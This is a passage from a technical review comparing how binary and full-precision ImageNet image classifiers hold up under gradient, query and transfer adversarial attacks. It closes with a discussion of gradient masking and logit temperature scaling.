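| 2016 method | 25.9% | 14.3% | 27.4% |
| XNOR-Net | 20.1% | 7.4% | 15.9% |
| DoReFa-Net | 17.5% | 6.1% | 14.2% |
| Bi-Real Net | 16.9% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
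| XNOR-Net++ | 12.0% | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| ReActNet | 14.1% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| ReCU | 18.0% | 5.1% | 13.6% |

The binary networks still do better than the full-precision network, so their advantage at this attack budget isn't an artefact of normalising. For most of them, though, the advantage is small in practice. ReActNet, the most accurate of the seven on clean images, classifies only 3.5% of the attacked images correctly, which is twice the full-precision network's accuracy.

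With only 1,000 images, some of the smaller gaps are also uncertain. The full-precision network's 1.7% corresponds to about 17 images. The standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to 0.4 percentage points for the full-precision network and just under 0.6 for XNOR-Net++, the weakest binary network under PGD. The gap between them is 1.4 points, or about two standard errors if the two measurements are independent. That is suggestive but not overwhelming. For the 2016 method the gap is 12.6 points, more than ten standard errors, so the choice of images can't account for it.

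Training adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. Zhao and colleagues report one trained network per method, and a second run with a different random start might give a network that resists attacks somewhat better or worse. Vemparala and colleagues' results have the same limitation.

### FGSM favours full precision

Vemparala and colleagues tested full-precision ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, along with four compressed versions of ResNet-18. One was pruned by removing whole channels. The others were XNOR-Net and two forms of ABC-Net, 1×1 (one binary version of the weights and one of the activations) and 3×3 (three of each). They cut the gradient attacks to FGSM and PGD because searching for adversarial images took much longer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

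Their FGSM results for ResNet-18 are as follows, with budgets in grey levels. The last column is normalised accuracy and the others are absolute.

| Version of ResNet-18 | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Normalised, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 69.00% | 12.82% | 8.16% | 5.19% | 2.95% | 18.6% |
| Pruned | 67.62% | 11.18% | 6.64% | 3.99% | 2.34% | 16.5% |
| XNOR-Net | 49.10% | 7.57% | 4.54% | 2.19% | 0.93% | 15.4% |
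| ABC-Net 1×1 | 51.07% | 9.11% | 4.65% | 2.30% | 1.13% | 17.8% |
| ABC-Net 3×3 | 59.83% | 11.33% | 5.73% | 2.65% | 1.43% | 18.9% |

In absolute terms, the full-precision network scores higher than the binary networks at every budget. After normalising, it falls behind in only one case, at 2 grey levels, where it scores 18.6% and ABC-Net 3×3 scores 18.9%. At 4 levels, it leads ABC-Net 3×3 by 11.8% to 9.6%. ResNet-50 does better than all of them, with 22.18% at 2 grey levels, or 29.4% after normalising. Moving to a larger full-precision network changed the FGSM results more than binarising the smaller one did.

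Vemparala and colleagues' result contradicts that of Zhao and colleagues. Both groups ran FGSM on an XNOR-Net version of ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues found that it kept 35.7% of its correct answers and the full-precision network 14.0%, whereas Vemparala and colleagues found the full-precision network ahead, 18.6% to 15.4%. The second study used a larger attack budget, but that can't easily explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues report that binary networks were ahead at every budget they tried, and the full-precision network did better in the second study despite the larger budget. The two XNOR-Nets also differ. One has a clean accuracy of 56.5% and the other 49.1%, and Vemparala and colleagues list 256×256 images, which are larger than the usual crop. Neither study shows which of these differences is responsible.

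### PGD favours binary networks

With PGD, Vemparala and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They used two budgets and between two and five steps, and the figures are absolute accuracies:

| Network | Budget | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full precision | 0.1 | 25.77% | 16.07% | 9.83% | 5.91% |
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.1 | 17.86% | 10.32% | 5.58% | 3.11% |
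| XNOR-Net | 0.1 | 13.16% | 11.46% | 10.06% | 8.84% |
| ABC-Net 3×3 | 0.1 | 23.90% | 20.81% | 17.80% | 15.07% |
| ResNet-50, full precision | 0.5 | 3.35% | 0.94% | 0.43% | 0.27% |
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.5 | 1.33% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| XNOR-Net | 0.5 | 5.67% | 3.07% | 1.57% | 0.78% |
| ABC-Net 3×3 | 0.5 | 8.31% | 3.70% | 1.59% | 0.66% |

At the smaller budget, binary networks overtake full-precision ones as the number of attack steps increases. After two steps, ResNet-18 is still ahead of XNOR-Net in absolute accuracy, and the two are nearly level after normalising (25.9% and 26.8%). After five steps, XNOR-Net classifies almost three times as many images correctly as ResNet-18. ABC-Net 3×3 overtakes even ResNet-50 at the third step and finishes 9 points ahead of it.

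At this budget, ABC-Net 3×3 is well ahead of ResNet-18 from the start, but XNOR-Net gains its lead only because each further step reduces its accuracy less. Each step after the second removes about 45% of ResNet-18's remaining correct answers but only about 12% of XNOR-Net's. XNOR-Net may have fewer adversarial images within the budget, or PGD may be slow to find them because it uses a substitute gradient. Five steps is very few, and running more would help to distinguish these explanations.

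None of the binary series in the table has levelled off by the fifth step. At the larger budget, XNOR-Net's accuracy halves with each step, and if that continued, ten steps would leave about 0.02%. At the smaller budget, its accuracy falls steadily by about 12% a step, which would leave about 1.3% after 20 steps if it continued. These are extrapolations, and attacks usually slow down as the easy images run out. On CIFAR-10, Vemparala and colleagues needed between 20 and 60 steps to push their smaller binary networks below chance accuracy, compared with five for the full-precision network. Five steps on ImageNet were probably enough to break a full-precision network but not a binary one.

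In their discussion, Vemparala and colleagues cite their results for PGD and their one black-box attack, but not for FGSM, as evidence that the robustness of binary networks extends to ImageNet.

### What a PGD budget of 0.1 means

Vemparala and colleagues state no unit for their PGD budgets and no step size for the ImageNet tests. The budgets are most naturally read as grey levels, as for FGSM. On CIFAR-10 they ran PGD with budgets from 0.1 to 2, and the numbers form one series. But 0.1 grey levels is less than a seventh of the budget in Zhao and colleagues' table. It would be surprising if five steps within so small a range reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 3.1%, close to the 1.7% that Zhao and colleagues measured.

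The other common scale, from 0 to 1, fits the results no better. On that scale, 0.1 would be about 25 grey levels, a visible change. Yet two steps of PGD left ResNet-18 at 17.9% accuracy, while a single FGSM step of 2 grey levels left it at 12.8%. The larger budget could do less damage only if the PGD steps were very small. The budget may instead apply after preprocessing, which usually divides pixel values by their standard deviation, so 0.1 would be roughly 6 grey levels. The study doesn't include enough information to decide between these readings.

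Rankings within the table don't depend on the unit as long as every network faced the same attack, but that is also uncertain. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the full step. The update rule printed by Vemparala and colleagues has no sign function and multiplies the step size by the gradient itself. This may only be a mistake in the formula. But if their code does the same, a network with small gradients gets a weaker attack, and binarisation can easily change the size of the gradients.

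### Twenty and fifty steps

Some of the same researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich later ran a longer attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-bit Convolutional Neural Networks*, Frickenstein, Sampath and colleagues (2024) tested ABC-Net with different numbers of binary weights and activations. They used 20 and 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.5, and averaged over five runs. They don't name the unit either, but it is probably grey levels, because they use a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 for adversarially trained networks in the same study, which is a standard choice in that unit.

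| Version of ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 69.01% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| ABC-Net 1×1 | 43.52% | 0.39% | 0.32% |
| ABC-Net 3×1 | 56.18% | 0.75% | 0.64% |
| ABC-Net 1×3 | 57.12% | 0.41% | 0.34% |
| ABC-Net 3×3 | 60.49% | 0.64% | 0.48% |

The first number after each ABC-Net is the number of binary versions of the weights, and the second is the number for the activations. Frickenstein and colleagues call a network broken when its accuracy drops below random guessing, which is 0.1% on ImageNet. By that definition, the full-precision network is broken, but none of the four binary networks are. The best binary network has an accuracy of 0.75%, which is ten times that of the full-precision network but still too low to be useful to someone relying on the device.

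The binary networks' accuracies were also still falling. Between 20 and 50 steps, ABC-Net 3×3 lost a quarter of its remaining accuracy, while the full-precision network's accuracy stayed the same. The 2021 PGD results show the same slow decline.

Comparing 3×1 with 1×3, Frickenstein and colleagues argue that extra binary weights increased robustness and that extra binary activations helped less. They reason that activations act as gates, so adding more of them gives the attacker more information about the gradient. On ImageNet the difference is about a third of a percentage point, so most of the support for their argument has to come from their results on smaller images.

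The longer attack also helps explain the disagreement over FGSM. Against FGSM with a budget of 2, the full-precision ResNet-18 kept 12.8% accuracy. Against 20 steps of PGD with what is probably the same budget, a ResNet-18 with practically the same clean accuracy kept 0.07%. Nearly all of the images still classified correctly under FGSM must therefore have had adversarial versions within the budget, which FGSM missed because it takes one large step in a fixed direction and can overshoot. The full-precision lead under FGSM consists of images like these, so it reflects a weakness of the attack and is little evidence of which kind of network is safer.

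### Stronger tests

PGD at 50 steps is a reasonable attack on a full-precision network, but nobody has shown that it is close to the best possible attack on a binary one. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many steps their PGD attack used. If they used few, the 2016 method's 14.3% could fall considerably with a longer run, much as XNOR-Net's accuracy fell from step to step in the other benchmark.

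AutoAttack, which none of these studies used, would address several of the problems. Its self-tuning versions of PGD would make the result depend less on the researcher's settings, and its Square attack uses no gradients, so a poor substitute gradient can't mislead it. AutoAttack also counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This is stricter than the robustness score of Zhao and colleagues, which averages over attacks of very different strength. Running AutoAttack on the 2016 method at 0.003 would take little compute and would show how much of the largest binary lead is real.

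*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) reports that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely against ImageNet binary networks of the usual design, which have full-precision first and last layers and added scaling factors. It reports no sign of gradient masking. The paper gives no table, budget or list of networks for this claim, so it can't be compared in detail with the two benchmarks. The claim agrees with the zero accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found at 0.03, but complete success for FGSM is harder to reconcile with the results of Vemparala and colleagues, whose XNOR-Net still had 0.9% accuracy at 16 grey levels.

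In a later version of their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues extended the tests from ResNet-18 to several architectures. They again found binary networks more robust than full-precision ones on large-scale data and less robust on small datasets, so the original result is unlikely to be specific to ResNet-18.

All the architectures in that version are convolutional. Binary vision transformers have improved quickly on clean images. *High-Fidelity Differential-information Driven Binary Vision Transformer* (2025) raised the accuracy of a binary DeiT-Small by 5 points over the previous best method, and Gao and colleagues report that their hybrid design outperforms binary convolutional networks. But there appear to be no published results for gradient attacks on binary transformers trained on ImageNet. The convolutional results may not apply to transformers, because a binary transformer can also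 round its attention weights, and an attacker would need a substitute gradient for that step.

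## Query and transfer attacks on binary networks trained on ImageNet

Attackers who can't use gradients usually succeed less often against binary ImageNet networks than against full-precision ones. Adversarial images exist, but query attacks often run out of queries before finding them. An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by training a second binary network, attacking it, and using the resulting images against the first.

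### Five query attacks at a budget of 0.03

Zhao and colleagues ran three score-based attacks (SPSA, NATTACK and Square) and two decision-based ones (Boundary and Evolutionary) on their eight versions of ResNet-18. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03, ten times the budget in their white-box table. They allowed Square 5,000 queries per image and the other attacks 10,000. The figures are normalised accuracies on 1,000 images.

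| Network | SPSA | NATTACK | Square | Boundary | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 32.23% | 0.29% | 0.14% | 79.31% | 49.46% |
| 2016 method | 53.64% | 2.06% | 2.80% | 69.78% | 83.94% |
| XNOR-Net | 57.51% | 3.85% | 3.85% | 71.88% | 83.36% |
| DoReFa-Net | 49.91% | 3.03% | 7.84% | 66.61% | 79.61% |
| Bi-Real Net | 48.68% | 3.88% | 7.41% | 70.55% | 84.03% |
| XNOR-Net++ | 58.47% | 1.49% | 1.49% | 69.87% | 83.10% |
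| ReActNet | 48.07% | 5.36% | 10.39% | 69.46% | 81.50% |
| ReCU | 49.91% | 4.45% | 5.57% | 69.02% | 79.11% |

Of 1,000 images, the full-precision network classifies about 693 correctly before the Square attack and 1 afterwards. ReActNet drops from about 601 to about 62, and XNOR-Net++ from about 546 to 8. ReActNet keeps 74 times as large a share of its correct answers as the full-precision network, but that ratio is misleading. Chance can't explain the gap between 62 images and 1, but a device that is wrong on 94% of attacked images is hardly more useful than one that is wrong on all of them. The same is true under NATTACK, where the full-precision network still classifies 2 images correctly and the binary networks between 8 and 32.

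SPSA shows a much larger gap in absolute terms. It leaves the full-precision network with 22% accuracy and the binary ones with 27% to 33%. But NATTACK sees the same scores, has the same number of queries and breaks nearly everything, so most of what survives SPSA survives because SPSA is inefficient. If $m$ is the number of random directions it tries, at two queries each, and $n$ the number of pixel values, the cosine of the angle between its estimate of the gradient and the true gradient is roughly

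$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n}}.$$

Spending all 10,000 queries on a single estimate would give 0.79 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.18 on an ImageNet crop, and the attack has to divide its queries among many steps.

White-box attacks with the same budget of 0.03 reduced the accuracy of all seven binary networks to zero. So when a binary network keeps 84% of its correct answers under the Evolutionary attack, nearly all of the images it still classifies correctly have adversarial versions within the budget that the attack failed to find. This gives some protection against an attacker limited to 10,000 queries, but that is not a very restrictive limit. At the speeds that Huckelberry and colleagues estimated for microcontrollers running a CIFAR-10 classifier, 10,000 queries would take between 6 and 41 minutes.

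The ranking of the binary methods also changes. The 2016 method does best under every white-box attack at 0.003 but is second from last among the binary networks under both NATTACK and Square. ReActNet, which has the lowest average under white-box attacks, does best under these two. A designer couldn't use results from one kind of attack to choose a method that resists the other.

### The Boundary exception

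Zhao and colleagues write that binary networks are consistently more robust under black-box attacks, but their own results for the Boundary attack contradict this. Under that attack, the full-precision network keeps 79.3% of its correct answers, while the binary ones keep between 66.6% and 71.9%. The smallest gap, with XNOR-Net, is about three standard errors. The full-precision network's lead is larger in absolute accuracy, at 55% against 38% to 42%. This exception is easy to miss because they also average the two decision-based attacks, and every binary network comes out ahead in that average.

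An attacker who sees only labels can choose between the Evolutionary and Boundary attacks. Evolutionary works better on the full-precision network and reduces its normalised accuracy to 49.5%. Boundary works better on all the binary networks but leaves them with at least 66.6%. The binary networks therefore keep an advantage when each network faces the attack that works better on it. The advantage is smaller in absolute accuracy, where the binary networks keep 38% to 42% and the full-precision network keeps 34%.

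The main difference between the two attacks is that Evolutionary adapts its random steps as it goes. Oddly, it is the stronger attack on the full-precision network, where normalised accuracy is 30 points lower than under Boundary, but the weaker one on the binary networks, where accuracy is 10 to 14 points higher. One possible reason is that the border between classes is more jagged in a binary network, so a successful step is little help in choosing the next one. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, and the settings of the two attacks may also contribute.

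### A genetic attack with a target class

Vemparala and colleagues ran GenAttack with a specific wrong class as the target for each image, using a population of six images and up to 1,000 generations, or about 6,000 queries. The "correct" columns give the percentage of images that the network still classifies correctly after that many generations, and the "target" columns give the percentage that it assigns to the target class. The perturbation budget is 8, presumably in grey levels.

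| Network (clean accuracy) | Correct, 200 | Correct, 600 | Correct, 1,000 | Target, 200 | Target, 600 | Target, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (75.43%) | 21.29% | 6.87% | 3.06% | 12.80% | 51.94% | 72.82% |
| ResNet-18 (69.00%) | 16.41% | 4.35% | 1.34% | 14.52% | 62.58% | 83.29% |
| XNOR-Net (49.10%) | 13.06% | 12.64% | 12.68% | 0.64% | 0.84% | 0.94% |
| ABC-Net 1×1 (51.07%) | 17.59% | 17.37% | 16.89% | 1.48% | 1.76% | 1.98% |
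| ABC-Net 3×3 (59.83%) | 26.00% | 25.26% | 25.58% | 0.68% | 0.92% | 0.96% |

After 200 generations, XNOR-Net is slightly less accurate than ResNet-18, but the attack has reached its target class on 0.64% of images for XNOR-Net, compared with 14.52% for ResNet-18. By the end, the attack reaches its target on 83% of images for ResNet-18 and fewer than 1% for XNOR-Net. Raising the budget to 12 changes little for XNOR-Net, which finishes with 10.82% accuracy and 1.22% of images in the target class.

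XNOR-Net lost 36 percentage points of accuracy before generation 200 but less than half a point between generations 200 and 1,000, so the attack had stopped making progress on the binary networks. The random noise that GenAttack starts with may have caused most of this loss. If so, binary networks are quite fragile to noise but hard to steer towards a chosen class. A simple test with plain random noise of the same size would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

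GenAttack also missed many adversarial images. At the same nominal budget, ABC-Net 3×3 kept 25.58% accuracy after 1,000 generations of GenAttack but only 2.65% after a single FGSM step. So for at least 22.9% of images, one step along a substitute gradient found an adversarial version that thousands of queries missed. This is partly because GenAttack has to produce a specific wrong class, while FGSM can produce any. But ResNet-18 shows the opposite pattern, with 5.19% accuracy after FGSM and 1.34% after GenAttack, so the target requirement can't be the whole explanation.

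### Binary surrogates transfer better

Zhao and colleagues also used SI-NI-FGSM to make adversarial images on each of their eight networks, then tested them on the others. On ImageNet, the images transferred well between binary networks but relatively poorly between binary and full-precision networks. The researchers infer that binary networks learn features similar to each other's but different from those of the full-precision network.

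An attacker who knows that a device runs a binary network should therefore train a binary surrogate. The attacker probably doesn't need to know which of the seven methods the manufacturer used, because attacks transferred well between them despite their different scaling factors and substitute gradients. The drawback of a binary surrogate is that the attack has to follow a substitute gradient, but the good transfer suggests that these gradients were accurate enough to find weaknesses that binary networks share.

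All eight networks have the same architecture, but an attacker may not know the target's. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) varied both architecture and precision on ImageNet. They found 1-bit networks hard to train on ImageNet and couldn't make them accurate enough with their quantisation method, so they left them out. Their 2-bit networks are the closest substitute. They used iterated FGSM with momentum and a budget of 16 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

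| Surrogate | ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-34, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 100.0 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 91.8 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 89.7 | 80.6 | 100.0 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 91.9 | 95.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

Against a 2-bit ResNet-18, attacks generated on a 2-bit ResNet-34 surrogate fail on 4.7% of images, and those generated on a full-precision one fail on 19.4%. Matching the target's low precision helps even when the architectures differ. Attacks from the full-precision surrogates still succeed more than three-quarters of the time, so even "poor" transfer can be enough for an attacker who accepts a change of 16 grey levels.

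Yang and colleagues did attack binary networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 grey levels. PGD on a ResNet-20 surrogate fooled two binary targets of other architectures on 47% and 48% of attempts. They then gave the surrogate 2-bit weights and switched its activations between 2-bit and full precision during both training and attack, which raised the success rate to 74% on both targets. With a ResNet-56 surrogate, the same changes raised the rates from 34% and 36% to 80% and 77%. An attacker can therefore adjust for precision, at least on small images.

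It is unclear how far this carries over to other binary ImageNet networks. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) found that transfer between networks with low-precision weights or activations depends on the architecture and, strongly, on the training algorithm. The training algorithm can't explain the ImageNet pattern above, because Zhao and colleagues trained all eight networks with the same one. To compare networks with different clean accuracies, Ravikumar and colleagues count only images that both surrogate and target classify correctly, then divide the number that fool the target by the number that fool the surrogate. That measure would suit binary targets, since they misclassify 40% or more of ImageNet images without any attack.

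*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) gives two common explanations for why attacks transfer poorly between networks of different precision. Rounding can map the original and altered values to the same number, which erases the change. The gradients of the two networks can also point in different directions. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports gradients nearly at right angles, especially when one network was fully binary. The second explanation looks weaker on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.1180 between the gradients of a full-precision surrogate and those of 16 targets, and 0.1196 for a 2-bit surrogate. This small difference is unlikely to account for much of the improvement in transfer.

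### Small image regions as an explanation

Both benchmarks explain the resistance to query attacks by which parts of the image a binary network relies on. They use class activation maps, which weight the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their contribution to the predicted class and show the result as a heat map over the image. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues observe smaller, more concentrated hot regions in all seven binary networks than in the full-precision one, with a less pronounced difference on CIFAR-10. They argue that a white-box attacker can locate these regions immediately from the gradient, whereas a query attacker has to search for them and is less likely to hit a small region.

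Few measurements support this. Vemparala and colleagues measured the effect for one CIFAR-10 picture of a car. On a scale of 0 to 255, the upper quartile of the heat map was 184 for a full-precision ResNet-56 and 98 for its XNOR-Net version. The ImageNet evidence consists of example pictures. The maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 has a 7×7 grid, so each cell corresponds to 32×32 pixels, and its value depends on a much larger part of the image.

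The argument has a more basic problem, which is that several of these attacks don't search for a region at all. SPSA changes every pixel value in every query, so it always hits the important ones. Suppose the network's score depends equally on $k$ of the pixel values and not on the rest. When SPSA averages $m$ random directions, the ratio of signal to noise in its estimate for each of the $k$ values is about

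$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}.$$

With 5,000 directions, this is 0.18 if the whole ImageNet crop matters and 0.58 if only a tenth of it does, so a smaller region should make the attack easier. The calculation uses a linear approximation, which fits a binary network badly, but it shows that concentration alone doesn't protect against whole-image attacks. The explanation would work better for attacks that change a few pixels at a time. It also predicts that binary networks do better under the Boundary attack, but they do worse.

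### Coarse responses to small probes

A rival explanation starts from the sign function. A small change to the image either flips no signs and leaves the output of the binary layers as it was, or flips one and makes that output jump. Either way a score-based attacker learns little about the slope. (Full-precision shortcuts soften this effect.)

Bernhard and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time by a tiny amount. ZOO reduced both a full-precision network and one with binary weights and real-valued activations to 0% accuracy. A network with binary weights and binary activations kept 56% accuracy, down from 79% on clean images. SPSA reduced this fully binary network to 16%, which Bernhard and colleagues attribute to SPSA estimating noisy gradients better. When ZOO succeeded on the fully binary network, its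 changes had an average ℓ2 norm of only 0.10, compared with 0.72 on the full-precision network. One would expect such small changes to succeed if the network's function is flat in most places and jumps in others.

Binary activations clearly stop ZOO, but this doesn't quite rule out small regions as the reason. ZOO works pixel by pixel, so a small region would hinder it, and binary activations might also make the regions small. On ImageNet, the sign-function account fits the near-total success of Square, which makes large changes to whole patches. It explains the results of decision-based attacks less well. These attacks use only labels, which are already all-or-nothing in a full-precision network, so the account must also assume that binary networks have a more jagged border between classes.

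The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to run SPSA on the same ImageNet networks with the same number of queries, varying the step size from a tenth of a grey level to several levels. If coarse responses protect the binary networks, their advantage should shrink as the steps grow. If small regions protect them, the step size should matter little. The larger steps are also the realistic ones, since an attacker who submits ordinary 8-bit images can't change a pixel by less than one grey level.

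A second experiment would give the attacker the class activation map and allow changes only in the region it highlights, for both kinds of network. If the small region explains the binary networks' advantage, most of that advantage should then disappear. A third test would use networks in which only the weights are binary. If their maps are as concentrated as those of fully binary networks, but query attacks break them as easily as full-precision networks, as ZOO did on CIFAR-10, the size of the region can't be the cause. Neither benchmark included any of these tests.

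## Whether gradient attacks measure the real robustness of binary networks

Ordinary gradient attacks have made some binary networks trained on small images look much more robust than they are. One such network kept 78% accuracy under PGD but almost none after a small change to the attack. Binary networks trained on ImageNet seem less prone to this problem, but nobody has ruled it out for the very small perturbations at which these networks do better than full-precision ones.

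### An advantage that a multiplier removes

Galloway and colleagues ran FGSM on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, which contains 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They compared a full-precision network, a plain binary one and a binary one with a learned scaling factor. The table gives the accuracy of the widest version of each, which has 256 filters in the first layer. The last column gives accuracy under a transfer attack, which also used FGSM.

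| Network | White-box, ε = 0.1 | White-box, ε = 0.2 | White-box, ε = 0.3 | Transfer, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 34% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary, no scaling factor | 89% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, learned scaling factor | 73% | 37% | 16% | 54% |

The budgets are on the 0–1 scale, so 0.1 is about 26 grey levels. At that budget the plain binary network is 15 points ahead of the full-precision one, and at 0.3 it is 61 points ahead. The binary network with a scaling factor has no advantage. Both binary networks have binary weights and activations in their hidden layers, so rounding to +1 and −1 can't by itself explain the plain network's high scores.

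The transfer attack gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its surrogate was a small two-layer network trained on the target's outputs, starting from only 150 images. As expected, the images it produced did much less damage than white-box FGSM to the full-precision and scaled networks, but they did far more damage to the plain binary network, whose accuracy fell to 39%. An attacker who has the weights can also use the transferred images, so the network's real accuracy at this budget is at most 39%, half of what the white-box test suggested.

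The apparent advantage also grew with the size of the network. At ε = 0.1, the plain binary network scored 75% with 64 filters in the first layer, 85% with 128 and 89% with 256. The full-precision network stayed at 74% or 75%.

### Two kinds of masking

Galloway and colleagues suspected that plain binary networks mask their gradients in two ways. The first involves the logits, the raw scores a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. In the 64-filter version, the plain binary network's logits were about four times as large as the other two networks'. Binary weights are much larger than typical full-precision weights, and the plain network has no scaling factor to compensate. A wider layer also sums more products, which would explain why the advantage grew with width.

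They compare this with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that turned out to rely on gradient masking. It trains a first network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ well above 1, which spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. A second network then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the defender sets $T$ back to 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down and are much larger than in training. Nearly all the probability goes to one class, the gradient vanishes, and FGSM fails more often. Plain binary networks have a similar effect without being designed for it. An attacker can defeat defensive distillation by guessing $T$ closely enough or by using a transfer attack.

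The second kind comes from the jumps in the sign function. Galloway and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute the logical AND of two inputs. When they binarised one hidden layer, the slope of the output became jagged, so an attacker could learn little from it about which way to change the inputs. They considered this kind harder to overcome. They also thought that some of the robustness was real, because binarisation limits what a network can fit and may lead to a better boundary between classes.

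Their results for a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack fit this second kind of masking, since the attack uses the logits directly instead of the probabilities. After 1,000 steps, plain binary networks had 19% accuracy, while the full-precision ones had reached zero long before. A binary version that redrew one layer's weights at random on every pass had 71% accuracy after 100 steps and 38% after 1,000. Zhao and colleagues regard the robustness from random weights as false, but the binary networks in the ImageNet benchmarks don't use them.

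### Five signs of masking

The usual tests for masking come from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their own attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

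- an attack with one step works better than one with many;
- a black-box attack works better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

An attack that makes good use of the gradient should show none of these.

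Gupta and Ajanthan looked for such signs in binary versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels, a step size of 2 and 20 steps. More steps didn't make the attack stronger, and images crafted on the matching full-precision network fooled the binary network more often than a direct attack did, just as on MNIST. A larger budget did make the attack stronger, which they attributed to the random change that PGD makes before its first step. Either of the first two results is enough to show that the attack is missing some adversarial images.

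The same attack reduced a full-precision VGG-16, an older 16-layer classifier, to 0.04% accuracy, but left a fully binary VGG-16 at 78.0%. Running the attack from 20 random starting points lowered the binary network's accuracy to 59.3%. The starting point would have mattered much less if the gradient had been informative.

### The error signal and the Jacobian

To find the cause, Gupta and Ajanthan split the gradient into two parts. A network turns its logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

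$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image $x$ is then

$$\nabla_x L = \psi J, \qquad \psi_i = p_i - 1_{i=y}.$$

The error signal $\psi$ is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The Jacobian $J$ lists how much each logit changes when each pixel value changes. If either part is close to zero, so is the gradient.

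Suppose a two-class network classifies an image correctly, with a gap of 120 between the two logits. The probability of the wrong class is about $e^{-120}$, or $8 \times 10^{-53}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. It also rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. Both entries of the error signal are then zero, so the gradient is zero whatever the Jacobian contains. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, which is also zero here, so the image doesn't change.

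Now multiply both logits by 0.05 before the softmax. The gap shrinks to 6, and the probability of the wrong class becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{6}} \approx 0.0025.$$

The gradient from the rescaled logits is small but usable. Rescaling does not change which logit is largest, so the network's prediction stays the same for every image. An adversarial image that the attacker finds with the rescaled logits therefore also fools the original network.

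A smaller gap can distort the gradient without making it zero. Above a gap of about 17, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to 1 but still stores a tiny probability for the wrong class. The gradient then points towards a higher score for the wrong class but not towards a lower score for the correct one, which the attacker also wants. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies both effects, underflow and rounding, as major reasons why gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

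Full-precision networks can have the same problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data. These networks often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. Binary networks are more prone to the problem when nothing limits the size of their logits.

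### How to choose the scale

Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the logits by one positive number $\beta$, a method known as temperature scaling. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \beta\,\psi(\beta)\,J.$$

The error signal disappears if $\beta$ is too large, and the whole gradient disappears if $\beta$ is close to zero, because the gradient is multiplied by $\beta$. They offer two ways to choose a value in between.

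Network Jacobian scaling uses one value for the whole network. It starts with the average singular value of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the network amplifies a small change in the image, and sets $\beta$ to one divided by that average. For a ResNet-18 with binary weights, the average was 35.3, so $\beta$ would be about 0.028. The method then makes sure that the network leaves a probability of at least $\rho$, usually 1%, for the wrong classes. With $d$ classes and a difference $\gamma$ between the highest and lowest logit, this holds whenever

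$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{(d-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

In the two-class example with a gap of 120, the limit is about 0.038.

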